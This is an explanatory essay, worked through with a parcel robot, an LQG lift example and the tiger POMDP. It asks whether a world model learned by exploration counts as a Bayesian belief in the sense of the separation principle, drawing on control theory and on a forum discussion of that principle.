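# World Models and Bayesian Beliefs: Does a Model Learned by Exploration Count as a Belief?

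## The question and the concepts it needs

A world model is an agent's representation of how its environment works, covering what follows from each action and what the agent will observe in each situation. A Bayesian belief is a probability distribution over something the agent does not know, revised by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Some writers take the separation principle, a result in control theory, as a reason to attribute beliefs to agents. The beliefs in that result are about the current state of the world. But much of what many artificial systems do is learn how the world works, and it is an open question whether what they learn is a belief in the same sense.

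### A robot in a building

A robot delivers parcels in an office building. Its *state* is the room it is in. It chooses an *action*, such as driving through the east door, which may take it to another room. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state for each current state and action. Each step has a *reward*, such as ten points for a delivery or minus one for each minute of travel. A *policy* is a rule that maps everything the robot has observed and done so far to its next action, and the robot's problem is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. If the robot sees its state, and the next state depends only on the present state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). If the robot gets only an *observation*, a partial or noisy signal of the state, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

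Suppose first that the robot has a correct floor plan but has just started up and cannot tell which room it is in. Rooms A, B and C lie in a row from west to east. A and C have carpet, and B has tiles. A floor sensor reads "carpet" with probability 0.9 on carpet and 0.2 on tiles. Before any evidence, the robot is equally likely to be in A or B, and this distribution is its *prior*. Then the sensor reads "carpet". To apply *Bayes's rule*, the robot multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Room A gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and room B gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, which rescale to 0.82 and 0.18. The robot then drives one room east, so the probabilities become 0.82 for B and 0.18 for C. A reading of "tiles" then raises the probability of B to 0.97.

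The distribution that the robot carries from step to step is its *belief state*. Singh (2026) and seven co-authors define it as a posterior distribution (one that already takes the evidence into account) over the states of the environment, given past observations and actions. If b(s) is the present probability of state s, then after action a and observation o the new belief is

b′(s′) = [ O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ] / P(o | b, a)

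T stands for the dynamics, O for the probability of each observation in each state, and the denominator rescales the result. *Acting with Reasoning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, calls this procedure filtering. It contrasts filtering with dead reckoning, in which a robot works out its position from its own movements alone. Wheels slip, the errors add up, and the estimate soon becomes useless. Filtering does better because each new observation corrects the prediction. But T and O are on the right-hand side of the formula, so the robot needs them before it can compute any belief state.

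In a second building, the robot has a beacon that always shows which room it is in, but no floor plan. The east door of room A opens onto a ramp, and the robot sometimes stops in B and sometimes rolls on into C. The robot doesn't know the dynamics, in this case the probability p that a trip through the door ends in B. After four trips, three of them to B, it could adopt the best-fitting value, p = 3/4. This is a *point estimate*, a single value with no record of how uncertain it is. Or it could start from a prior on which every p between 0 and 1 is equally likely and apply Bayes's rule. This gives a *posterior over models*, a probability distribution over the possible dynamics, here with a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.18. After 400 trips, 300 of them to B, the point estimate is still 3/4, but the standard deviation of the posterior has shrunk to about 0.02. The robot needs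 to know how uncertain its estimate is to decide whether ten more trial trips are worth the battery power.

The *world model* is the agent's representation, learned or given, of the dynamics and of how observations arise from states, but usage varies. The forum post *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* follows a convention on which a world model is an MDP without its reward, and extends the convention to POMDPs. *Acting with Reasoning* lets "model" cover the state of the world at a particular time, the dynamics, or both, so the robot's 0.82 for room A and its floor plan would each qualify. Peterson and Verstynen (2019) use the term even more broadly, treating world models as memories. Bayesian models are one of many kinds on their list, which also includes counts of visited places and recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one input to the next.

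### Belief in the decision-theoretic sense

The technical use of "belief" grew out of an everyday one. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press write that people say a rat pulls a lever because it believes food will come and wants the food. Decision theory represents the belief and the desire numerically, assigning a probability to each way the world might be and a utility to each outcome, such that the agent picks the action with the highest probability-weighted utility. A belief in the decision-theoretic sense is a probability that helps explain the agent's choices in this way and that the agent revises by conditioning, which means that its new probabilities are its old ones conditional on the evidence. This definition relies heavily on choices, an emphasis that the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces to the ordinalists of the early twentieth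 century, such as the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who held that only people's choices offer a secure basis for claims about utility. Leonard Savage later proved that probabilities and utilities can be recovered together from preferences that meet certain axioms.

Under this definition, an agent can have beliefs about things that do not exist. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) describes how to check whether a physical system holds beliefs about the hidden state of a given POMDP and acts optimally on them. The hidden states and the reward are part of the interpretation. They need only exist mathematically, and the hidden state need not match any state of the external world. For example, a robot with the wrong floor plan still has belief states and can update them correctly, even though they are about a building it is not in.

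### A post and a comment

On 31 August 2026 Fernando Rosas published "The separation principle: where do beliefs and desires come from?" on the forum LessWrong. Rosas takes the working definition "agency = beliefs + desires" and tries to derive it. He starts with the problem of finding the policy, a mapping from histories to actions, that earns the most reward. This problem is defined only in terms of behaviour and doesn't mention beliefs, inference or internal representations.

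By the separation principle, an agent that cannot see the state of its world can, under certain conditions, split its problem into two steps without doing any worse. It first computes the belief state from its history, without using the reward, and then chooses its action from the belief state alone.

In Rosas's reading, beliefs arise in the first step and desires in the second, because only the second depends on the reward. Beliefs are then features of an optimal solution, whereas folk psychology assumes them from the start. Another forum post, *Feedback is central to agency*, reaches a similar view by considering how much computation an agent needs. Its example is a vehicle that searches jointly over hypotheses about the traffic and plans for driving through it. The vehicle would have to store all the sensor data it has ever collected and search every combination of hypothesis and plan.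 Separating perception from planning avoids this and produces beliefs as a by-product.

Rosas himself limits the claim in two ways. He writes that the principle is normative, not descriptive, meaning that an optimal agent *can* consist of an inference part and a control part, but a given agent need not work that way, least of all a policy trained end to end by gradient descent (the usual training method for neural networks). He also grants that the problem included a reward from the beginning. The principle explains why one can treat desires separately from beliefs, but not why an agent has desires in the first place.

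He does expect a near-optimal agent to compute something as informative as the Bayesian posterior, because the belief state is sufficient for optimal behaviour. This goes further than the theorem, which does not show that the belief state is necessary. For example, if the best action in every room is to drive east, the robot can act optimally without any information about where it is.

Rosas also claims that the inference and control parts can be replaced independently, so that a new reward requires only a new control part and a changed environment requires only a new inference part. He is right about the reward, but a changed environment can also require a new control part, because control depends on the environment's dynamics too. If the parcel robot is moved to a building whose doors lead to different rooms, it needs new routes even if it always knows which room it is in. Both parts use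 the world model, but neither produces it.

A commenter under the post suggested that an agent might skip beliefs and work directly from its observation history. Rosas agreed that some implementations of the optimal policy compute no beliefs. He replied that the principle shows there is one implementation in which Bayesian beliefs are the interface between two modules, so beliefs are a result of the analysis, not an assumption. The commenter accepted this, but then cited a theorem about reward-free exploration, in which an agent collects data about the dynamics before it receives any reward and plans afterwards. The commenter wrote that exploration can form beliefs, but "not necessarily Bayesian beliefs". To the commenter, the result looked closer to world-modelling, for which many other unsupervised techniques exist. Nobody in the thread answered this.

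The comment conflates two distinctions. The first is between uncertainty about the dynamics, which an agent reduces by exploring, and uncertainty about the present state, which the belief state in Rosas's derivation represents. The second is between keeping a full distribution and keeping a single best guess. The robot's figures show that the two distinctions are independent.

| | Single guess | Distribution |
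|---|---|---|
| State | room A | 0.82 for A, 0.18 for B |
| Dynamics | the ramp ends in B three times in four | posterior over p with mean 2/3 and standard deviation 0.18 |

So an agent can have both a world model and Bayesian beliefs. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, also a forum post, describes a Bayesian agent whose world model is a large causal diagram, without treating the two as in conflict. The commenter is still right about the gap, because Rosas's derivation takes the dynamics as given and justifies only what the agent computes from them. It doesn't cover how an agent learns the dynamics, and the agent may learn them in the way described in the left-hand column of the table.

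### Five questions

Whether the justification extends that far depends on the system. Five questions let us compare systems ranging from a linear controller to a trained neural network.

1. What is the uncertainty about, the state or the dynamics? The state changes as the robot drives, so its knowledge of the state can go stale. The slope of the ramp stays as it is, and evidence about it accumulates. Many agents are unsure about both at once.

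2. Does the agent hold it as one guess, a set or a distribution? A set would be, for example, every floor plan that fits what the robot has seen so far, with no weights attached. *Acting with Reasoning* warns that most control problems are not "separable", which seems to contradict Rosas, who thinks separation holds under fairly general conditions. But the textbook means finding the single best model of the world and then acting on that, whereas Rosas's POMDP version hands over the whole distribution. Suppose the shortest route out of room A goes north, and the north door of room B opens onto a staircase. A planner (the procedure that chooses actions) that receives only "room A" sends the robot north. One that receives 0.82 and 0.18 can have it read the floor sensor again first.

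3. Does the agent revise it by Bayes's rule? For the robot the answer is a matter of arithmetic. It is harder to settle for an agent like the one in *ABBEL* (2025), where a large language model writes its belief state in ordinary sentences and acts on those sentences in place of the full history. A sentence such as "the parcel is probably in the kitchen" can move in the right direction after new evidence without moving by the right amount.

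4. Does a planner that receives only this lose anything? A summary that loses nothing needed for the prediction or decision at hand is a *sufficient statistic*. The incentive to find one is large: according to *Decision Processes*, from the same textbook as *Acting with Reasoning*, a policy that depends on the whole history grows exponentially in size with the length of that history. The word "only" matters as well. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, point out that in many systems built on language models the predictor can bypass the summary and read the history itself, so that good predictions are no evidence of a good summary. Their remedy is to let predictions depend on nothing but the summary and the action.

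5. Is it the same whatever the reward? The filtering formula contains no reward, so the robot's belief about its room would serve equally well for delivering parcels or watering plants. Real agents economise. Another commenter on Rosas's post objected that beliefs about matters an agent will never care about waste computation, and Rosas agreed that it would be more efficient to estimate only the aspects of the environment that bear on the task. *ABBEL* builds this in from the start, with beliefs about "task-relevant variables". An agent that economises in this way needs to know something about its rewards before it can decide what to have beliefs about, and a robot that has only ever tracked rooms and parcels will have nothing to go on when someone asks it which plants are dry.

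## A linear controller with known and with fitted dynamics

The best-known version of the separation principle covers the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, which is simple enough to solve exactly. The dynamics are *linear*, so the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, plus noise. Each observation is also a weighted sum of the state variables, plus noise. The noise is *Gaussian*, which means it follows a bell curve. The controller minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward, and the cost is *quadratic*, so it grows with the squares of the state and the action.

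Suppose the parcel robot has to wait in front of a lift while passers-by keep bumping into it. Its state x is its distance from the lift in metres, negative on the west side. In each step a range sensor returns a reading y of its position with a random error v, the robot drives u metres, and bumps displace it by a random amount w:

x′ = x + u + w,  y = x + v

Both w and v have mean zero and variance 1. Each step adds a penalty of x² + u², for being away from the lift and for driving. To keep the formulas short, we assume that the robot chooses u just before that step's reading arrives.

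### Two gains

If the sensor were perfect, the robot would only have to decide how hard to correct. Let Px² be the part of its expected future cost that depends on its present position. The best action minimises x² + u² + P(x + u)², the cost of this step plus the cost of starting the next one from x + u. The minimum is at u = −Px / (1 + P). Substituting it back gives the Riccati equation P = 1 + P / (1 + P), which simplifies to P² = 1 + P, so P = 1.618. The *control gain* P / (1 + P) is 0.618, so the robot drives about 62% of the way back to the lift in each step.

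With the noisy sensor the robot also has to estimate where it is. Its belief state is a Gaussian with mean x̂ and variance Σ. A reading cuts the variance from Σ to Σ / (1 + Σ), and the bumps then add 1. Once these two effects balance, Σ = 1 + Σ / (1 + Σ), or Σ² = 1 + Σ. This is the same equation as before, so Σ = 1.618. The new mean is

x̂′ = x̂ + u + 0.618 (y − x̂)

This is the *Kalman filter*, the form Bayesian filtering takes when everything is linear and Gaussian. The *filter gain*, Σ / (1 + Σ) = 0.618, determines how far the estimate moves when a reading differs from it.

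The solution to the whole problem is to feed the filter's mean into the controller designed for a perfect sensor, so u = −0.618x̂. For example, if the robot's estimate is 2 metres, it drives 1.236 metres back. If the sensor reading taken before that move is 3 metres, one metre more than expected, the new estimate after the move is 2 − 1.236 + 0.618 = 1.382 metres.

The two gains are equal only because all the variances and cost weights are 1. If the cost weight on driving is raised to 6, the control equation becomes P² = 6 + P, so P = 3 and the control gain falls to 1/3. The filter gain stays the same because the filter equation contains no cost weights. A noisier sensor lowers the filter gain and leaves the control gain unchanged.

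| Problem | Control gain | Filter gain |
|---|---|---|
| All variances and cost weights equal to 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Driving costs six times as much | 0.333 | 0.618 |
| Variance of the sensor error six times as large | 0.618 | 0.333 |
| Dynamics x′ = 2x + u + w | 1.618 | 1.618 |

In the last row, the robot's distance from the lift doubles at every step unless the robot corrects it. Both gains change, so here a changed environment requires a new controller as well as a new filter.

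### Why the mean is enough

It may seem odd that the controller uses x̂ and ignores Σ. The reason is in the algebra of squares. If the robot chooses u when the ideal action would be −0.618x, it adds 2.618 (u + 0.618x)² to its expected cost. It doesn't know x, so it has to average over its belief state, and the average is

2.618 (u + 0.618x̂)² + Σ

The action appears only in the first term, which is zero at u = −0.618x̂ whatever the variance is. The second term is the added cost of not knowing x. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, give the same split for continuous time. The noisy sensor doubles the robot's average cost per step, from 1.618 with a perfect sensor to 3.236.

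Under a quadratic cost, the mean would be enough even if the belief had two peaks. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be three metres west or three metres east of the lift. Its mean position relative to the lift is zero, so it stays put. This is the right choice because driving u metres either way would raise the expected squared distance from 9 to 9 + u². If the cost depended only on whether the robot was within half a metre of the lift, it should instead drive about three metres east or west, but a planner could not work this out from the mean alone.

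The robot also has no reason to take Σ into account for the sake of later steps, because its actions cannot make Σ smaller. Its position estimate accounts for u, so driving shifts the true position and the estimate by the same amount. The difference e between them follows e′ = 0.382e + w − 0.618v, which does not contain u. The robot could therefore compute all its future variances before its first move.

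This step is harder to prove in continuous time. Georgiou and Lindquist write that early writers often took it for granted, although a nonlinear controller might in principle extract more information from the data than a linear one. The difficulty doesn't arise in discrete time, because each action depends only on data already received.

When actions do affect the quality of the observations, the mean is no longer enough to choose the best action. Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026) study a linear system in which the signal in each reading is proportional to the action (*Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*). A controller that treats its estimate as the truth acts weakly whenever the estimate is close to zero, so it gets a weak signal, learns little, and tends to keep its estimate close to zero. For some parameter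 values, this controller does hardly better than a sequence of actions fixed in advance, while a controller that occasionally makes a larger move to get a clear reading has an advantage that grows in proportion to the number of steps. The dynamics are fully known in all of these cases.

### What the theorem assumes

Acting on an estimate as if it were the truth is called *certainty equivalence*, and the idea comes from economics. According to van de Water and Willems's *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory* (1981), Herbert Simon and Henri Theil stated it first. Separation is a weaker property because the rule the agent applies to its estimate can differ from the one it would use if it saw the state. W. M. Wonham proved a separation theorem of this kind in 1968 for costs that need not be quadratic. Georgiou and Lindquist call the paper pioneering but the proof "far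 from simple", and they object to some of its technical assumptions, such as requiring as many sensor signals as state variables.

Baltieri and Buckley (2018), in *The modularity of action and perception revisited*, ask whether the separation principle could describe animals, and they list what it assumes:

- The dynamics and the observations are linear.
- The noise in both is Gaussian.
- The agent knows the variances of the noise (and the covariances, if there are several state variables).
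- The cost is quadratic.
- The estimator has access to everything that affects the state, including the agent's own actions.

They call these conditions necessary and sufficient, which is too strong, because Georgiou and Lindquist prove a version of the result for noise that is not Gaussian and can contain sudden jumps. Their version requires the controller to use the true conditional mean, which a Kalman filter may no longer compute. Linearity is harder to drop. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, show that certainty equivalence is not optimal for nonlinear systems in general, though they bound the loss when the cost and the dynamics are smooth.

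Baltieri and Buckley think that a living organism might meet most of the conditions approximately, for instance because a nonlinear system looks linear close to an equilibrium. They have doubts about the last condition, that the estimator has an accurate copy of every motor command, and it is disputed whether brains have one. In the example above, a filter that was not told about the drive of 1.236 metres would estimate the robot's position as 2.618 metres instead of 1.382. Its error would then depend on the robot's actions, and the cancellation that made the variance independent of those actions would fail.

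The list leaves out known dynamics, which the theorem assumes, as Rosas's derivation does. The world model is therefore an input to the theorem rather than a result of it. The coefficients of x and u go into the Riccati equations, which give the gains whether or not the coefficients are right.

### A failure with known dynamics

Even with correct dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, a linear controller may not be optimal if the information is split between controllers. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, pointed out that theorists had proved linear controllers optimal only for a single controller with perfect memory. He then constructed a problem with two controllers and two steps. The first controller sees the initial state x₀ exactly and can shift it, at a cost of k² times the square of the shift. The second doesn't know x₀ and sees the shifted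 state through noise of variance 1. It then shifts the state again, at a cost equal to the square of the state's remaining distance from zero.

Let the standard deviation of x₀ be σ = 1/k. As k approaches zero, the cost of the best pair of affine rules (linear plus a constant) approaches 1, while the cost of Witsenhausen's design approaches 0.404. In his design, the first controller moves every positive x₀ to σ and every negative x₀ to −σ. These two points are so far apart that the second controller can almost always distinguish them despite the noise. In the standard test case, with k = 0.2 and σ = 5, *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) gives a cost of 0.959 for the best affine pair and 0.404 for Witsenhausen's design. The best solution it reports has a cost of 0.167.

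The first controller's action also gives the second controller information. To interpret it, the second controller computes the posterior mean of the shifted state, which requires knowing the rule the first controller follows. The estimation problem therefore can't be solved before the control problem is settled. This can happen when two robots share a task, but never with a single robot that remembers everything it has seen and done.

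Researchers have not settled how common such failures are. In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) claim that linear rules are optimal for every k if σ is at most 1/2, and that for larger σ they are optimal only if k is above a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 their formula puts the threshold at about 1.98, whereas *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* describes k = 1 as a case where affine rules are known to be optimal. These claims contradict each other, though the gain from a nonlinear rule at k = 1 may be too small for a numerical search to find.

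### Fitting the dynamics

Now suppose the robot's dynamics are x′ = ax + bu + w, with a and b unknown. For simplicity, its sensor is perfect. The robot makes some trial runs and estimates a and b by least squares, which minimises the sum of its squared prediction errors. It then solves the control equation as if these estimates were exact. This is certainty equivalence again, but with a point estimate of the dynamics instead of the state.

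The LQG theorem doesn't cover this step, and replacing unknown dynamics by their mean is ambiguous because the result depends on how the system is written. Van de Water and Willems discuss a system whose coefficient a is random. Suppose a is either 0.25 or 2.25, with equal probability. An engineer who averages a gets a coefficient of 1.25. Another engineer might write the same system with c = √a, which is either 0.5 or 1.5. The mean of c is 1, and squaring it gives a coefficient of 1. The engineers have the same information but end up with different controllers, and in this example only the first is optimal. Van de Water and Willems avoid the ambiguity by averaging over actions. They find the best action for each possible outcome of the uncertain quantities, then take the expected value of these actions given the observations.

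Engineers plug in fitted values anyway, and there is now a good explanation of why this often works. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that if the errors in the fitted coefficients are no larger than ε, and ε is small enough, the resulting controller's cost exceeds that of the optimal controller for the true system by at most a constant times ε². They compare this with a robust controller by Dean and colleagues, whose design accounts for possible model error and whose bound on excess cost is proportional to ε.

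The scalar example shows the same pattern. Suppose the true values are a = b = 1, and the robot estimates a correctly but overestimates b. If its estimate of b is 1.1, its control gain is 0.591 instead of the best value, 0.618, and its average cost rises by 0.14%. If its estimate is 1.2, the gain is 0.566 and the cost rises by 0.54%, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the increase in cost. In the proof, a small error in the model causes a roughly proportional error in the solution of the Riccati equation, and therefore in the gain. But the cost curve is flat at the best gain, where the cost is lowest, so a small error in the gain raises the cost roughly in proportion to the square of that error.

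Mania and colleagues also prove the quadratic bound for the partially observed problem, and they believe it is the first such guarantee for that problem. The agent must now also estimate the filter gain and how states produce observations. The bound only requires the fitted model to match the true one after a suitable change of coordinates, because the data don't determine which coordinates to use for a hidden state. A model with the robot's position in feet fits the readings as well as one in metres. Errors in the fitted model carry over to the agent's belief state. If the filter gain is slightly off, x̂ is no longer exactly the posterior mean.

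### When the error is too large

The bound holds only if ε is small enough, and how small depends on the system. Suppose a robot with very slippery wheels has a true b of 0.1 but estimates it as −0.1. The error is 0.2, the same as for the robot that estimated b as 1.2 and lost half a percent. But because this estimate has the wrong sign, the robot drives away from the lift instead of back toward it, and its distance from the lift grows by almost 10% per step without limit.

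No single error tolerance can work for every system. Mania and colleagues show this with a system whose actions have almost no effect. A tiny error in fitting it can produce a model in which actions have no effect at all, and then the Riccati equation has no solution. They relate their result to an older one by Doyle, who showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed gain margin, which is the range within which the strength of the control signal can be wrong without making the system unstable. The two results are compatible because the tolerance in the newer one varies with the system.

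The robust controller tolerates much larger errors, and the constants in its guarantee are milder. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness matters when the uncertainty is moderate, and that certainty equivalence performs better once the estimates are good. Dean and colleagues had already observed both effects in experiments. The robust controller receives a point estimate and a bound on its error from the learner, which in effect give it a set of possible models without probabilities.

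Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, consider a system without actions, x′ = ax + w. After T steps, with T large, the least-squares estimate of a has a standard error of about √((1 − a²)/T). For a = 0.9, this is about 0.044 after 100 steps and 0.0044 after 10,000. In general, the error from N samples shrinks like 1/√N, so the bound on the excess cost of certainty equivalence shrinks like 1/N, while the bound for the robust controller shrinks like 1/√N. These rates apply only after what Tsiamis and colleagues call a burn-in time, because before then the data may not have exercised every part of the system.

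More recent papers are consistent with this division between small and large samples. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) bounds the excess cost when the data come from N runs with random actions. The bound's main terms are proportional to 1/N, and the remainder shrinks faster. When N is large, the bound matches a known lower bound, so using the data more cleverly would gain little. The main terms also weight the uncertainty about each coefficient by how much the cost depends on it. The same data may therefore be enough for one cost function but too few for another, even with the same dynamics.

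*Adversarially Robust Multitask Adaptive Control* (2025) argues that certainty equivalence makes poor use of data from a single system and is especially difficult when data are scarce. As an alternative, it describes repeatedly refitting the model while the controller runs. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025) extends certainty equivalence to nonlinear systems. The agent searches for the policy that would do best if the fitted model were true. The paper measures the model's prediction error on trajectories from a particular policy. This is a serious restriction in practice, because a model that a robot fits while driving slowly may have a tiny error on slow trips and still be useless for planning a fast one.

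*Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) extends the quadratic bound to costs that ignore some aspects of the state, and gives an explicit formula for the limit on the model error ε. Below this limit, the fitted controller exists, keeps the true system stable and has an excess cost of at most a constant times ε². But the formula depends on properties of the true system, such as how quickly it settles under the optimal controller, so an agent that has only a fitted model can't calculate the limit. It doesn't know its ε either.

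### When a point estimate can do the work of a belief

In the LQG problem, the planner can use a point estimate of the hidden state without loss, but the agent as a whole still needs a distribution. The filter needs Σ to weight each reading. Without a variance, a robot could not determine whether a surprising reading should move its position estimate by ten centimetres or a metre. The agent has a full Bayesian belief about its position, but it passes only the mean to the planner because the covariance does not depend on its actions.

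Acting on a point estimate of the dynamics increases the cost unless the estimate is exactly right. The increase is negligible if the agent has plenty of relevant data, the cost responds smoothly to errors in the estimate, and the agent doesn't have to decide whether to collect more data. Mania and colleagues also analyse agents that keep learning while they act. Their certainty-equivalent controller adds random noise to its actions, with a variance that shrinks like 1/√t. Its total excess cost after T steps grows roughly like √T, which is close to the best possible. But the designer chose the noise schedule. A controller that treats its model as exact has no reason of its own to experiment, because it assumes there is nothing left to learn about the dynamics.

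It is also doubtful whether the fitted model is a belief in the decision-theoretic sense. Read as a probability distribution, it puts all its weight on one pair of values for a and b, and conditioning can't change a probability of one. When the robot refits its model after more trial runs, it replaces the old model instead of updating it by Bayes's rule. Yet with Gaussian noise and a flat prior, the least-squares values are exactly the mean of the Bayesian posterior over a and b, so the robot could have kept the whole posterior with little extra computation. This would have helped the robot with slippery wheels. Its estimate of −0.1 had a standard deviation of 0.2, which is too large to tell which way the wheels will move it.

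## The tiger problem: a belief about a hidden state when the model is known

In the LQG problem, the planner can ignore the variance of its estimate because the cost is quadratic and no action changes how much the robot will later know. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a small POMDP in which neither condition holds. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and it then hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side otherwise. Listening doesn't move the tiger. Opening a door ends the round, and a new one begins with the tiger behind a random door. The agent knows all of these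 rewards and probabilities, so it is uncertain only about where the tiger is.

### Two sounds from the left

Let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. After a sound from the left, Bayes's rule gives

b′ = 0.85b / (0.85b + 0.15(1 − b))

One such sound raises b from 0.50 to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.97. The pattern is easier to see in the odds, b / (1 − b). Each sound from the left multiplies the odds by 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.67, and each sound from the right divides them by the same number. Two sounds from the left therefore raise the odds from 1 to 5.67 and then to 32.1, while one sound from each side leaves them unchanged.

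If the agent opens the right-hand door, its expected payoff is 10b − 100(1 − b) = 110b − 100. This is −45 before any sound (b = 0.5), −6.5 after one sound from the left (b = 0.85) and about +6.7 after two (b = 0.97). An agent that acts only on its best guess opens the door too early, because its guess is already "left" after one sound. The guess is the same after two sounds, so no rule that receives only the guess can treat the two cases differently. Kaelbling and colleagues consider defining the belief state as the most probable state and reject this as "not sufficient in general".

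The distribution also determines the value of listening again. Suppose the agent has heard one sound from the left and has two actions remaining. If it opens the right-hand door now, its expected reward is −6.5, and its best last action is to listen in the new round, for a total of −7.5. If it listens instead, it receives −1 and hears the left side again with probability 0.745, after which it can open the right-hand door for an expected 6.68. Otherwise b returns to 0.50 and the agent does best to listen once more. The total is −1 + 0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 × 1 = 3.72. Listening doesn't change the tiger's location, so all of this advantage comes from the change in the agent's belief.

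If the rounds continue indefinitely and later rewards count for somewhat less than earlier ones, the best policy Kaelbling and colleagues find is to listen until one side is two sounds ahead. This takes 2.7 sounds on average and earns about 4 points per round, while an agent that always opens after the first sound loses 7.5 points per round. If there were only one round, the agent would do better to wait for a lead of three, which earns about 5.2 points, because waiting would not delay any later rewards. The formula for b is the same in both cases.

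### From hidden states to beliefs

The same method works for any POMDP with known dynamics. Åström was among the first to develop it, in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965).

The belief state is a sufficient statistic. Suppose two histories lead to the same belief b. For any action a, they then give the same expected reward, ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. They also give the same probabilities for the next observation. After that observation, both histories lead to the same new belief, because the filtering formula takes only b, the action and the observation as inputs. Repeating this argument shows that the two histories give the same expected future rewards under any plan. For example, the agent can treat "left, right, left" exactly like a single "left".

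Beliefs therefore evolve as a Markov process, meaning that the probabilities of the next belief depend only on the present belief and the action. From a belief of 0.85, listening leads to 0.97 with probability 0.745 and to 0.50 with probability 0.255. Weighted by probability, these average to 0.85, so the agent expects listening to change its belief but not to raise or lower it on average.

We can now define a new decision problem, the *belief MDP*, whose states are the beliefs and whose reward is ρ(b, a). The agent always knows its own belief, so nothing in the new problem is hidden. The highest value the agent can reach from each belief satisfies

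V(b) = maxₐ [ ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

Here b′ is the belief after action a and observation o, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The best policy in the belief MDP is also optimal in the original problem, a result called the separation theorem for POMDPs. No policy in the original problem can do better, because its expected reward at each step is ρ of the belief its history has produced. The agent can carry out the best policy in the original problem by running a filter and looking up the action for its current belief.

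Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that the reward ρ looks strange, since an agent seems to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in a good state. They answer that a filter built from the correct model gives each state its true probability, so ρ is the true expected reward. This no longer holds when the model is incorrect. An agent that thinks its hearing is right 99% of the time will reach b = 0.99 after one sound and expect 8.9 points from opening the door it thinks is safe, but it will lose 6.5 on average.

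There are infinitely many beliefs, so solving the belief MDP could be hopeless. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, showed that if finitely many steps remain, V is convex in b and consists of finitely many linear pieces. In the tiger problem with one action left, it is the largest of three linear functions:

V(b) = max( 110b − 100, −1, 10 − 110b )

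These are the values of opening the right-hand door, listening, and opening the left-hand door. Listening is best for b between 0.10 and 0.90. The graph is lowest in the middle, where the agent knows least. When more steps remain, each linear piece stands for a complete contingency plan, such as "listen, then open the right-hand door if the sound comes from the left, and otherwise listen again".

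### Other summaries that work

An agent can play the tiger game optimally without computing any probability. It needs only a counter n, the number of sounds from the left minus the number from the right since the last door was opened. It opens the right-hand door at n = 2 and the left-hand door at n = −2. Kaelbling and colleagues extract this counter automatically from their solution of the belief MDP. They call the result a *plan graph*, in which each node contains an action and each observation leads to another node. Five nodes are enough for an agent that starts each round at b = 0.50.

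The counter works so well because the two kinds of sound are equally reliable, so they cancel out. An agent whose hearing is right only 65% of the time needs a lead of five and a larger graph. With a lead of four, b is 0.92 and opening the door would earn 1.5 points on average, but the agent still does better to keep listening. There is no known limit, in terms of the problem's size, on how large such a graph may have to be. So the advantage of belief states is that the same method produces them for every POMDP, while someone has to discover a counter for each problem.

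The full history is also sufficient, since the agent could compute b from it, but it holds more information than the agent needs. Ten sounds can form 1,024 sequences, which give only 11 values of n.

Computational mechanics, the study of the structures that optimal prediction requires, groups histories into *causal states*. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for all future observations, whatever the agent does next. In the tiger problem, these are histories with the same n. In other problems, causal states can be coarser than beliefs. Suppose the first growl also reveals the tiger's sex, and nothing the agent hears later depends on it. The agent's belief still includes the tiger's sex, but its causal state doesn't. This matters only if the reward depends on the tiger's sex. If males bite harder, for example, an agent that keeps only what it needs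 to predict sounds won't have all the information it needs to choose a door.

*Predictive state representations* do without hidden states altogether. They consist of the probabilities of *tests*, which Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, defines as a sequence of actions together with an event in the observations that follow. For the tiger problem one test is enough: listen, and hear the left side. Its probability is p = 0.15 + 0.70b. After a sound from the left, the agent can update p directly:

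p′ = 1 − 0.1275 / p

This raises p from 0.50 to 0.745, then to 0.829. The formula includes only the next sound, not the tiger, but we can recover b from p at any time.

| Summary | No sounds | One from the left | Two from the left | Enough for the best action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | empty | left | left, left | yes |
| Counter n | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Belief b | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.97 | yes |
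| Predictive state p | 0.50 | 0.745 | 0.829 | yes |
| Best guess | none | left | left | no |

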